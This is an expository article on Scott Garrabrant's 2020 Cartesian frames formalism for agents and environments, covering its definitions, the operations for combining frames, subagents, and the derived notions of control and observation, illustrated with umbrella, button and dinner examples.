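# Cartesian Frames: Scott Garrabrant's 2020 Formalism of Agents and Environments

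## What is a Cartesian frame, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A Cartesian frame describes an agent's situation as a table. Each row is one way the agent can choose to be, each column is one way everything outside the agent can be, and each entry is the possible world that results from that row and column. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of safe artificial intelligence, introduced the idea in twelve posts on the forum LessWrong between 22 October and 11 November 2020. He wanted to describe agents, their choices and their parts without starting from an agent placed outside the world it acts on.

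### The agent outside its world

In the usual mathematical model of an agent, the agent sends an action to the environment, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the exchange repeats. Garrabrant calls this the cybernetic agent model. Its best-known instance is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment it might be in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses AIXI as both foil and inspiration, Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski grant that it does reasonably well in all such environments, under some assumptions. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI.

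Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because it isn't part of the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. AIXI describes agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a theory of embedded agents like Emmy.

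It is also unclear what it means for Emmy to "choose". She will take only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world like any other, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and that decides by searching for proofs about what follows from each action. Suppose the agent found a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". It would then take the $5, which makes the first half of the sentence true. The second half is also true, because its condition is false. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, then, the agent finds the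 proof and takes the smaller bill.

Hutter accepts this description of his agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and make the same comparison to a person playing a video game. To address the problem, they study a modified version that predicts its own actions and its percepts with a single distribution, as products of the same rules. If each percept repeats the action before it, an adversary who picks the actions can keep the modified agent from learning that rule, although a standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning when the environment is deterministic. In 2020, Garrabrant had looked for a different basic object instead of modifying AIXI.

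### Hutter, Pearl and game theory

In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for his first talk on the subject, Garrabrant (2020) lists three "conceptual parents": Hutter's cybernetic agent model, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

Motivated by Hutter's work, Garrabrant wanted a formalism that would serve the same purpose as the cybernetic model while treating the split between agent and environment as a useful approximation.

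Garrabrant took his method from Pearl's theory of causation, which starts from a joint probability distribution over many variables. This distribution is purely relational, recording how often values occur together, and has no arrows. From patterns in it, one deduces a causal diagram with arrows, which bring in functions and something that looks like time. Garrabrant hoped to do the same for agency, starting from a static set of worlds and deducing inputs, outputs and time. Unlike Pearl, he did not want to assume that the worlds come already divided into variables.

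The Cartesian frame came from game theory. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first post of Garrabrant's sequence, uses the ultimatum game to explain the plan. One player offers 6 or 3 out of a pot of 12, the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A tree diagram of this game (its extensive form) shows who moves first and who knows what. A matrix (its normal form) shows only strategies and results, and in it the responder has four strategies, one for each combination of responses to the two offers. A game theorist might try to reconstruct the tree from the pattern of the matrix without its labels, much as Pearl infers causal arrows from a table of probabilities. Garrabrant wants to do something similar for agents, starting from a Cartesian frame and working out what the agent can control and observe, which smaller agents it contains, and what comes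 before what.

### The definition, and two people with umbrellas

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of agent options, E is a set of environment options, and · is a function from A × E to W. For each agent option a and environment option e, the function gives a world, a · e. The definition includes no probabilities or utilities.

A possible world is usually a complete history, described at whatever level of detail is convenient. An agent option, which Garrabrant calls a "possible agent", is broader than an action. It is a way the agent could be, and may be a policy that covers the agent's whole lifetime.

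Garrabrant's standing example is a person who may or may not carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. There are four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). If the person has to decide without seeing the weather, the frame, C₁, is

| C₁ | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella (u) | ur | us |
| no umbrella (n) | nr | ns |

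If the person can look out of the window first, the frame, C₂, is

| C₂ | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella (u) | ur | us |
| no umbrella (n) | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain (u↔r) | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun (u↔s) | nr | us |

The worlds and the weather are the same in both frames, and looking out of the window adds only two rows. The four rows of C₂ cover every way of pairing a rainy world with a sunny one. The responder's four strategies in the ultimatum game follow the same pattern, and Garrabrant later uses it to define observation without requiring a sensor.

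Garrabrant gives u and n no special status as the real actions from which the other two rows are built. Someone could just as well take "match the weather" and "go against the weather" as the basic choices, which would make always carrying an umbrella the complicated conditional policy, and the frame would still be the same table.

### An object with a history

Mathematicians already knew this object as a Chu space. It is named after Po-Hsiang Chu, who worked out the details as a student of Michael Barr and whose master's thesis became an appendix to Barr's 1979 book. Chu spaces turn up in many places. For example, a topological space is a Chu space whose rows are points and whose columns are open sets, with a 1 where the point lies in the set and a 0 where it does not.

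*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the second post, consists mostly of standard facts about Chu spaces, which Garrabrant interprets in terms of agency. Chu spaces provide a semantics for linear logic, a formal logic with two versions each of "and" and "or", so he could reuse these connectives as ways of combining agents.

The simplest operation is the dual, which swaps the agent and the environment. The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e, so its table is the transpose of C's. The dual of C₁ has the weather as its agent, with rain and sun as its options, and the person as its environment. Every theorem about agents therefore gives a theorem about environments without a separate proof.

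The meaning of the transposed theorem is less certain, and Garrabrant admits that something odd may be going on. The agent's options are possible in the sense that the agent could take them, while the environment's may be possible only in the sense that the agent does not know which one holds. On that reading, the dual swaps choice with uncertainty, so the question of what the agent will do becomes the question of which game it is in.

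### Comparing agents

To compare two frames over the same worlds, Garrabrant uses the standard maps between Chu spaces. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The map g takes agent options forward from C to D, and h takes environment options backward from D to C. Garrabrant suggests thinking of the pair as an interface through which the agent of C can play against the environment of D. The agent picks a, which counts as g(a) in D's table, and the environment picks f, which counts as h(f) in C's table. The equation requires both tables to give the same resulting world.

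The only morphism from C₁ to C₂ maps u, n, rain and sun to themselves. It satisfies the equation because the first two rows of C₂ are a copy of C₁.

There is no morphism in the other direction, from C₂ to C₁. Such a morphism would have to send the row "umbrella only if rain", which contains only ur and ns, to one of the two rows of C₁. If it sent the row to u, some column of C₂ would have to yield the outcome us in that row to match the sunny column of C₁. If it sent the row to n, some column would have to yield nr to match the rainy column. The row contains neither outcome, so no such morphism exists.

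Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, because D's agent can copy any strategy that C's agent has and so can guarantee anything C's agent can. The person at the window can guarantee that the world will be ur or ns, meaning an umbrella exactly when it rains. The person who cannot see the weather has no row that does this, so the person at the window is strictly stronger. This follows from the structure of the two tables, with no mention of information. Taking duals reverses the direction of the morphism, so the weather, treated as the agent, is stronger against someone who cannot see it.

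A frame can be stronger in two different ways, however, and *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives an example of each. A student is deciding whether to study for a test. Yesterday she could also have copied a classmate's answers for a sure A+, but she has since renounced that option, so yesterday's frame has one more row than today's. If instead she learned today that her teacher is demanding, her frame would lose a column. A morphism runs from today's frame to each of the others, but none runs between those two. Having more options and facing fewer possible environments both count as strength, and there is no general way to weigh one against the other.

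The two notions can conflict. For example, one frame might have two rows and two columns, where three entries are some default world and the fourth is a world that comes about only if agent and environment "shake hands" on it. Another might have one row and one column, containing only the default world. Morphisms exist in both directions between these frames. The large frame's agent has an option that the small frame's agent lacks, while the small frame's agent has an environment that can do less to interfere. Garrabrant concedes that his slogan about strength conflates the two notions. He also knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists between two given frames, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, a class of problems for which computer scientists generally expect no fast method.

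Morphisms in both directions do not make two frames the same, so Garrabrant needs a separate notion of sameness, called biextensional equivalence. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if, after duplicate rows and duplicate columns are merged in each, their tables are the same up to the order and labels of rows and columns. For example, if the person in C₁ owns a black umbrella and a red one, but the worlds in W do not specify the colour, the table gains a third row identical to the first. Merging the two identical rows gives back C₁, so the new frame is equivalent to C₁. If W did specify the colour, the rows would differ and the frames would not be equivalent.

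In terms of morphisms, two frames are equivalent if there is a morphism each way and a round trip brings every option back to itself or to a duplicate. The handshake frame is not equivalent to the one-entry table, because the round trip loses the handshake. Garrabrant's philosophical reason for treating equivalent frames as the same is that he does not want to be too much of a realist about agent options. He therefore counts two options that never lead to different worlds as one option.

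### Is the agent still outside?

An obvious complaint is that Cartesian frames look as dualistic as AIXI, because they separate the agent's rows from the environment's columns and don't explain how the agent picks a row. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote an extended summary of the sequence for his Alignment Newsletter, objected that a frame takes choice as fundamental, so one cannot apply it directly to deterministic physical laws, under which a person's action is already determined. In his view, a frame models what agency looks like from the inside, and readers should not expect it to show, for example, how to find agents within a neural network.

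A reader of the first post also argued from physics. If every pair of choices led to a different world, as in C₁, the table would be little more than a record of who chose what. The interesting frames have repeated entries, as C₂ does. But microscopic physics does not merge different states into one, so W has to be a coarse, large-scale description, perhaps one tailored to a particular agent. The reader asked why different agents should then share the same W, and guessed that the purpose was to describe agents that have other agents as parts. Garrabrant confirmed this.

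Garrabrant's answer to the charge of dualism depends on that shared W. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he agrees that a frame adopts the basic conceit of Hutter's agents, but he considers the boundary between agent and environment to be one of many ways to divide the same worlds, not a feature of the worlds themselves. The four umbrella worlds can also be described by a frame with four rows and one column, whose agent is the person and the weather together, or by a frame with one row and four columns, which is the view of a powerless bystander. Shah gives the example of a sports team. If the team is the agent, the environment is the pitch and the opponents; if one player is the agent, the environment also includes the teammates. AIXI has no counterpart to this, since its boundary is part of its definition. A frame also doesn't require the agent to exist in every world. One variant of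 the umbrella example has a column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born.

At least one later work, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), adopts frames for this reason. It uses them to divide the world into agent and environment while still treating the agent as embedded in that world.

Other researchers have independently supported the idea that the boundary is a matter of choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue from reinforcement learning, without citing Garrabrant, that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. They go further than Garrabrant and hold that whether a system is the source of its own actions,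 has a goal, or adapts also depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of such frames to future work. Cartesian frames provide a mathematical definition of the boundary, but not of goals or adaptation.

This seems a good reply to the charge of dualism and a weaker one to the point about choice. The agent with the two bills had trouble saying what would happen if it took the $10, when it could prove that it would not. A Cartesian frame has a row for taking the $10, with the resulting worlds already filled in. The formalism does not explain where those entries come from, and Garrabrant openly treats an agent's ability to choose freely among its options as the "most fundamental building block". Shah says that if one is modelling some part of the world as able to make choices, a frame is a suitable tool for describing its perspective.

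The definition of a Cartesian frame doesn't determine which parts of the world should be modeled as agents. Shah illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural example in which the agent is the Earth's atmosphere. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, the ice sheets either melt or don't, and the world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does, and neutral otherwise. This table of outcomes meets every condition in the definition, although Shah thinks nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent.

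## How are agents combined, and how are they divided into subagents?

Garrabrant uses a few operations from linear logic to combine frames over the same worlds. He then asks when one agent is part of another.

### Who picks the game?

Suppose the weather is certain. The person's frame then has one column, with the entries ur and nr on a rainy day and us and ns on a sunny day. These two frames can be combined into one in two ways, depending on who picks the day.

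In the sum, the agent picks. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the agent options of the sum C ⊕ D are everything in A and everything in B. Its environment options are pairs (e, f), since the environment needs an answer ready for either game. An option a from A then gives a · e, and an option b from B gives b ⋆ f. The sum of the rain frame and the sun frame is

| rain frame ⊕ sun frame | (r, s) |
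|---|---|
| rain game, umbrella | ur |
| rain game, no umbrella | nr |
| sun game, umbrella | us |
| sun game, no umbrella | ns |

The agent here settles the weather as well as the umbrella, so this is the frame of the person and the weather taken together.

In the product, C & D, the environment picks which game is played. The agent's options are pairs (a, b), with one move for each game, and the columns are those of C followed by those of D. Two possible moves on each day give four pairs, and Garrabrant shows that the result is C₂, the frame of the person at the window. For example, "umbrella only if rain" is the pair with u for the rain game and n for the sun game.

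The two operations are duals, so transposing two frames, taking their sum and transposing the result gives their product. The sum's agent is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both original agents, and the product's agent is the strongest agent that is no stronger than either. C₂ is therefore weaker than the rain frame, even though it has twice as many rows, because the person in the rain frame can count on rain.

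### Two people and one button

The tensor, C ⊗ D, describes two agents acting together as a team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the seventh post of the sequence, pictures a supervisor who takes over a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. The rows are easy: the team chooses a pair (a, b), one option for each member. The columns take more thought. Once Bob has chosen, a column for the team has to supply an environment for Alice, and once Alice has chosen, it has to supply one for Bob. Both routes must lead to the same world. A column of the tensor is therefore a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that

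a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and every b in B.

This is the same thing as a morphism from C to the dual of D.

In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds differ only in whether the button ends up down or up. Alice's frame is below, and Bob's looks the same.

| Alice | someone else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| press | down | down |
| don't press | down | up |

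We can find the columns of the tensor by solving the equation for g and h. If Alice presses, the button goes down even if Bob doesn't press, so g must give Bob the column where someone else presses. Similarly, if Bob presses, h must give Alice the column where someone else presses. If neither presses, the equation requires the two frames to agree, so Alice and Bob either both get the column where nobody else presses or both get the column where someone else does. These two solutions are the tensor's two columns.

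| Alice ⊗ Bob | no outsider presses | an outsider presses |
|---|---|---|
| both press | down | down |
| only Alice presses | down | down |
| only Bob presses | down | down |
| neither presses | up | down |

If only Alice and Bob have access to the button, the second column is spurious. It is in the table because neither Alice's frame nor Bob's specifies who the "someone else" is. Shah calls the possible outsider Charlie. In *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, Garrabrant (2020) gives a version in which the button destroys the Earth, and he points out that the column is spurious only under one interpretation. If three people were in the game, the tensor would be right.

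Finer worlds would also solve the problem. Shah notes that if W recorded who had pressed, the two individual frames would determine the team's frame. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* works through a similar case in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. When each world records who voted for the party, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has two columns, one for each way Luke can vote. When the worlds record only whether the party happens, the tensor has six columns, including one in which there is no party whatever Jack and Kate do. These six columns are correct for a different voting system, in which a coin flip decides between majority rule and making one of the three a dictator. Once duplicates are merged, Jack's frame is the same under either system, and so is Kate's, which shows that two people's frames do not contain everything about how the people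 are related.

Garrabrant's remedy is the sub-tensor, which is the tensor with zero or more columns deleted. Moving Bob's choices back among the columns must still give a frame equivalent to Alice's, and moving Alice's choices back must give one equivalent to Bob's. There are four ways to keep or delete the two columns of the button table. Deleting the first column removes "up" from the table and makes Alice's frame unrecoverable, which rules out two of the four. The other two are the full tensor and the table with only the first column, which is the team Shah had in mind.

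Sums have spurious columns too. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose Alice gets 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. The sum of an Alice committed to cooperating and an Alice committed to defecting has four columns, while Alice's real frame has two. The extra columns are a Bob who copies her move and a Bob who does the opposite, which are impossible because Bob cannot see her move. A sub-sum deletes columns under a similar condition, which here means that all four payoffs must remain somewhere in the table. Of the 16 possible sets of columns, 7 meet this condition, including the two columns of Alice's real frame.

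The tensor makes sense only for agents that don't overlap. If the person in C₁ formed a team with a copy of himself, one copy could choose to take the umbrella while the other chose to leave it at home. No world fits both choices, so the resulting table has rows but no columns.

The remaining two operations are par and lollipop. Par, written ⅋, is the dual of the tensor. Garrabrant did not expect to use it often, because it is trivial whenever some fact about the world is determined outside both agents. In lollipop, written C ⊸ D, the agent's options are the morphisms from C to D. Garrabrant reads it as "D with a C-shaped hole in it", like a football team missing a player.

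### What makes one agent part of another

Garrabrant calls a footballer a subagent of a team. He also calls a person who has promised never to do something a subagent of their earlier self, who could still have done it. He makes the philosophical claim that these two kinds of subagent are primarily one concept. Early drafts of "Embedded Agency" already used the word in the titles of two sections, one about keeping an agent's parts in line with the whole and one about delegating to a successor.

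Garrabrant's currying definition shows the idea of a subagent most clearly. It is named after the standard trick of turning a function of two arguments into a chain of one-argument functions. Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be the frame of the larger agent, and let Z = (Y, X, ⋄) be a frame whose "worlds" are the elements of B, the options of D's agent. In Z, a choice from Y and a choice from X together determine what D's agent does. Plugging Z into D gives a frame with rows Y and columns X × F, in which y and (x, f) lead to the world (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f. The agent of a frame C is a subagent of D's agent if C is equivalent to a frame built from D in this way.

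In the football example, the rows of Z are the player's options, the columns are what the teammates might do, and each entry is what the team does as a result. Plugging Z into the team's frame adds the opponents and the referee to the player's environment, which gives the player's frame.

The button is the smallest example. The frame that treats Alice and Bob as one agent has two rows, down and up, and a single column. Z has Alice's two options as rows and Bob's two options as columns, and each entry is the team's choice, which is "up" only if neither presses. Plugging Z into the team's frame gives back Alice's frame.

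For a promise, Z has one column. If the person in C₁ promises to carry the umbrella, Z's only entry is u, and plugging Z into C₁ leaves only the top row. Formally, a commitment deletes rows. The definition does not require that anyone deliberated or that the smaller agent came later.

An equivalent test, the covering definition, is easier to use in proofs. Under this definition, C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D such that h(f) = e. Alice passes because there is one morphism for each thing Bob can do, and together they reach both of her columns. One can recover the game from this test by using all the morphisms from C to D as the columns of Z, with g(a) as the entry for option a and morphism (g, h). Shah found the general notion of subagent so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary and described only its two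 special cases.

Garrabrant shows that two different agents can be parts of each other, using the example of a choice between cake and pie. Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

Alice and Bob as a single agent have a frame with two rows, cake and pie, and one column. Alice is a member of that team and so a subagent of it. But if Alice promises not to delegate, she deletes the third row of her own frame. Its two columns become identical, and merging them gives the team's frame. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice, even though the two original frames are not equivalent. The third row resembles a mixed strategy in game theory, with Bob as the coin. Garrabrant conjectured that when two agents with finite frames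 are subagents of each other, their frames always differ by adding or removing rows of roughly this sort. He found infinite frames where this explanation fails, and he had no full account of when two agents are subagents of each other.

### Fewer options, or coarser ones

*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020), the ninth post, distinguishes two kinds of subagent, one like an agent bound by a promise and the other like a member of a team. C is an additive subagent of D if, up to equivalence, both have the same columns and the rows of C are some of the rows of D. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W such that C's agent chooses from X and faces Y × Z, while D's agent chooses from X × Y and faces only Z. The choice from Y is therefore part of C's environment but belongs to D's agent. An additive subagent has fewer options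 than the whole agent, while a multiplicative subagent has less refined options, because each option settles only part of what the whole agent does.

Additive and multiplicative subagents are named after sub-sums and sub-tensors. An additive subagent always has a partner that Garrabrant calls its brother, and the larger agent is a sub-sum of the two. For the person who promised to carry an umbrella, the brother is the counterfactual self who promised not to. A multiplicative subagent has a sister, and the larger agent is a sub-tensor of the two. For a footballer, the sister is the rest of the team.

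The two kinds can also be described using the game that determines what the larger agent does. The subagent is additive if some such game has only one column, and multiplicative if some such game includes every option of the larger agent among its entries.

This description makes the first decomposition theorem easy to prove. The theorem is that, for any two frames C₀ and C₁, C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of some middle frame that is an additive subagent of C₁. The proof, which Garrabrant repeats in a 2021 paper with the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, starts from the game through which C₀'s agent influences C₁'s. Some options of C₁ may never occur as entries in that game. Deleting their rows from C₁ gives the middle frame, which is an additive subagent of C₁ because it has the same columns and a subset of its rows. The same game,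 plugged into the middle frame, still gives C₀, and every row of the middle frame occurs in the game, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of the middle frame. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

Garrabrant illustrates the split between additive and multiplicative subagents with a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, the football team is an additive subagent of the undecided group, and Alice as a footballer is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. He concedes that the split may feel less natural in other cases.

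A second, similar theorem covers morphisms. There is a morphism from one frame to another exactly when deleting columns from the first and then adding rows gives the second, up to equivalence. A morphism therefore consists only of the two kinds of strength in the student's exam example, facing fewer environments and having more options.

It is still debatable whether "subagent" refers to one idea or two. Garrabrant cites the simplicity of his general definition as partial support for treating it as one. The first decomposition theorem adds support, since it shows that the general definition covers only combinations of the two cases he started from. But a category theorist who commented on the sequence pointed out that mathematics already has a stricter standard notion of a part, the subobject. For frames, a subobject requires a single morphism from the part to the whole that sends different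 agent options to different agent options and whose backward map reaches every column of the part.

A promise passes this stricter test, but Alice at the button fails it. She faces two columns and the team faces one, so no single morphism can reach both of hers. The covering definition is wider because it allows a different morphism for each column. A team member needs this because each combination of teammates' choices connects the member to the team in a different way. The stricter, standard notion therefore includes commitment but not, in general, membership of a team, which counts somewhat against the claim that the two belong together. The commenter guessed that Garrabrant had avoided the stricter notion on purpose, and suggested that it might still be useful for breaking morphisms into parts.

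### Moving choices across the boundary

Four operations turn a single frame into related ones. Two of them are committing, which deletes some of the rows, and assuming, which deletes some of the columns. For example, assuming rain in C₂ leaves one column with repeated entries, and merging the rows that have the same entry gives the rain frame.

Garrabrant also defines these operations by a property of the world. To commit to a property, the agent keeps only the rows in which every entry has it. If the person in C₂ commits to staying dry, the two rows that remain are always carrying the umbrella and carrying it only if it rains. Committing to getting wet would leave no rows, because no row guarantees it.

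Externalising moves a choice from the agent to the environment. One first groups the agent's options into blocks. Choosing an option then amounts to choosing a block and a plan that names one option from each block. After the choice of block is externalised, the agent chooses only the plan, and the environment chooses the block.

Shah's example is Alice deciding on dinner. Give her two recipes, curry and soup, and two restaurants, one Thai and one Greek, with nothing else in doubt. Her original frame has four rows and one column. Externalising the choice of whether to cook or eat out gives

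| Alice's remaining plan | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| curry, Thai | curry | Thai |
| curry, Greek | curry | Greek |
| soup, Thai | soup | Thai |
| soup, Greek | soup | Greek |

This agent is the part of Alice that carries out whichever goal her higher-level planning sets. It has a response to each possible goal, like the person at the window. Externalising the plan and keeping the choice of block gives the planner instead, whose two rows are "cook" and "eat out" and whose environment settles the details. The planner and the part that carries out the goal are sisters, and both are multiplicative subagents of Alice. Commitment divides Alice differently, into one agent who will certainly cook and another who will certainly eat out, and these two are brothers.

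Internalising moves a choice from the environment into the agent. Internalising "cook or eat out" in the last table gives eight rows and one column, and merging duplicates restores Alice's original four options. But internalising does not always undo externalising. In C₁ the person has no control over the weather, so externalising the weather changes nothing. Internalising it afterwards gives the frame with four rows and one column, whose agent decides whether it rains.

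### What philosophers might do with subagents

The 2021 paper by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presents this part of the theory to philosophers. Decision theorists mostly study how to evaluate the acts available to an agent, and the paper offers a way to study the acts themselves, including how the acts of several agents combine. Its main example is a corporation, in which a personal assistant might be a subagent of both the sales department and the whole company, but not of the finance department.

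They hope this will help explain how individual and group rationality are connected. According to the independence thesis, rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Some earlier work on the thesis counted a group as rational if all its members did well, so the group had no acts of its own. A combined frame gives the group its own options, so one could judge it by the same standard as a person, such as maximising expected utility. The three contrast this with social choice theory, where Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns combining individuals' preferences over one fixed set of alternatives. In a Cartesian frame, the group's options can differ from those of its members.

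They also suggest asking whether the members' values agree with the group's, how much disagreement the group can tolerate before it stops acting successfully, and which members are most important to keep aligned with it. Another proposal concerns models of language evolution, in which simple signalling agents join into hierarchies. A precise notion of subagent might justify treating a community of learners as a single learner.

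The paper does not carry out any of these proposals. Testing whether a group maximises expected utility requires probabilities and utilities, which a frame lacks. Utilities should be fairly easy to add, according to the paper, which leaves open how a probability distribution over the environment's options would interact with the rest of the theory.

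## What can an agent control, and what can it observe?

The usual model of an agent defines actions and observations as what passes along two channels. A Cartesian frame has no channels, so Garrabrant must derive both notions from the pattern of the table. He defines them for properties of the world, where a property is the set S of possible worlds in which it holds. For example, "it rains" is the set {ur, nr}.

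### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

S is ensurable in C = (A, E, ·) if some row of the agent's table lies entirely inside S, meaning there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E. S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside S, meaning there is an a in A such that a · e is outside S for every e in E. The agent controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

The person in C₁, who decides without seeing the weather, controls two properties, which Garrabrant's slides list as {ur, us} (having an umbrella) and {nr, ns} (not having one). The person at the window, in C₂, controls these two and two more, {ur, ns} (having an umbrella exactly when it rains) and {nr, us} (having one exactly when it doesn't).

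These properties are facts about the world that the agent can make true or false, rather than actions, and they may be distant effects of what the agent's body does. Garrabrant likes this because people using the theory then do not have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

Whatever follows from an ensurable property is also ensurable. By carrying the umbrella, the person in C₁ ensures "umbrella or rain", which is {ur, us, nr}. But the person can't prevent "umbrella or rain", because that would require a row containing only ns. So an agent may control a property without controlling everything that follows from it.

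It follows from the definitions that an agent controls something exactly when two of its rows have no world in common. If S is the set of worlds in the first of these rows, choosing that row ensures S and choosing the other prevents it. The atmosphere in Shah's climate example has no such pair, because "neutral" appears in both of its rows. As Shah points out, it can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it, but there is no property that it controls.

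A person can also fail the test. Suppose a meteor might strike before the person at the window is born, and call the resulting world m.

| C₃ | rain (r) | sun (s) | meteor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella (u) | ur | us | m |
| no umbrella (n) | nr | ns | m |
| umbrella only if rain (u↔r) | ur | ns | m |
| umbrella only if sun (u↔s) | nr | us | m |

Every row now contains m, so no row prevents a set S that includes m or ensures one that leaves m out. The person therefore controls nothing, although they can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella".

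It seems wrong that a person should control nothing just because there was a remote chance that they would never exist. Garrabrant offers two ways to avoid this conclusion. We can count ensurable and preventable properties as the agent's outputs, or we can assume that there is no meteor, which deletes the third column and restores the four controllable properties of C₂. Garrabrant's early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable properties, and he added controllable ones much later.

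Ensurable properties also follow simpler rules than controllable ones when frames are combined. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post of the sequence, shows that the agent of a product can ensure only what it could ensure in both frames. The agent of a sum can ensure whatever it could ensure in either, except in a degenerate case. Garrabrant at first claimed that the rule for sums also held for controllable properties, but deleted the claim when a reader posted a counterexample. The claim fails, for example, when a frame in which rain is certain is summed with one in which the agent can prevent rain but not ensure it. In the first frame, the agent can ensure rain but not prevent it. The agent of the sum chooses between the frames, so it controls whether it rains, though neither original agent did.

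### Observing as being able to condition

For observation, Garrabrant asks what the agent can make its choices depend on. An agent observes S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "a₀ if S holds, a₁ otherwise". More exactly, there must be an option a such that, for every environment option e,

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

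The person in C₁ does not observe the rain, because the policy "umbrella if it rains, no umbrella otherwise" would need a row with the entries ur and ns, which C₁ lacks. C₂ has that row and every other combination of a rainy entry with a sunny one, so the person at the window observes the rain. The only other observable properties in C₂ are "it is sunny" and the two trivial ones, the empty set and the set of all worlds. In C₁ only the trivial ones are observable.

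Shah compares this with a neural network's inputs. If we think of the network as choosing its parameters, and if its parameters can be set to make its output any function of its input, then the network observes its input in Garrabrant's sense.

An agent that observes two properties also observes their negations and every combination of them with "and" and "or". Observation therefore covers whatever follows logically from what the agent observes, and raw sensory data has no special status. Adding options (rows) never reduces what an agent controls, but it can reduce what the agent observes. A person who has promised to carry the umbrella has only one row and can trivially follow every conditional plan built from it. If the person can also leave the umbrella at home, the conditional plans include "umbrella only if rain", which isn't available in C₁.

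### Why nothing is both

If there is at least one environment option, no property is both controllable and observable. Suppose S is both, and let e be any environment option. The agent can prevent S, so it has an option a₀ for which a₀ · e is outside S, and it can ensure S, so it has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e is inside S. Because the agent observes S, it has an option a equivalent to "a₀ if S holds, a₁ otherwise". If a · e is inside S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S, and if a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S, so both cases are contradictory.

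If the world a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no such S exists. Shah likens the impossible option to the sentence "this sentence is false".

The argument requires only one column that contains both a world in S and a world outside it. It therefore proves the stronger result that if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S holds. The converse is false, since in C₁ the environment alone determines the weather but the person still can't observe it.

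It also follows that an agent can ensure a property S that it observes only if S is inevitable. If a row ensures S, every column contains a world in S, and observability then requires every other world in the column to be in S too. The theorem needs at least one column, because in a table with rows and no columns the agent trivially ensures, prevents and observes everything.

### The bystander and the god

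A powerless bystander has one row, with the four umbrella worlds as its entries. This agent controls nothing and observes everything, because any two of its options are the same option, which already counts as "the first if S, the second otherwise". In C₃ the person likewise observes whether the meteor strikes, even though they were never born in the world where it does. At the other extreme, the person and the weather together form an agent with four rows and one column, which controls all 14 non-trivial properties and observes none of them.

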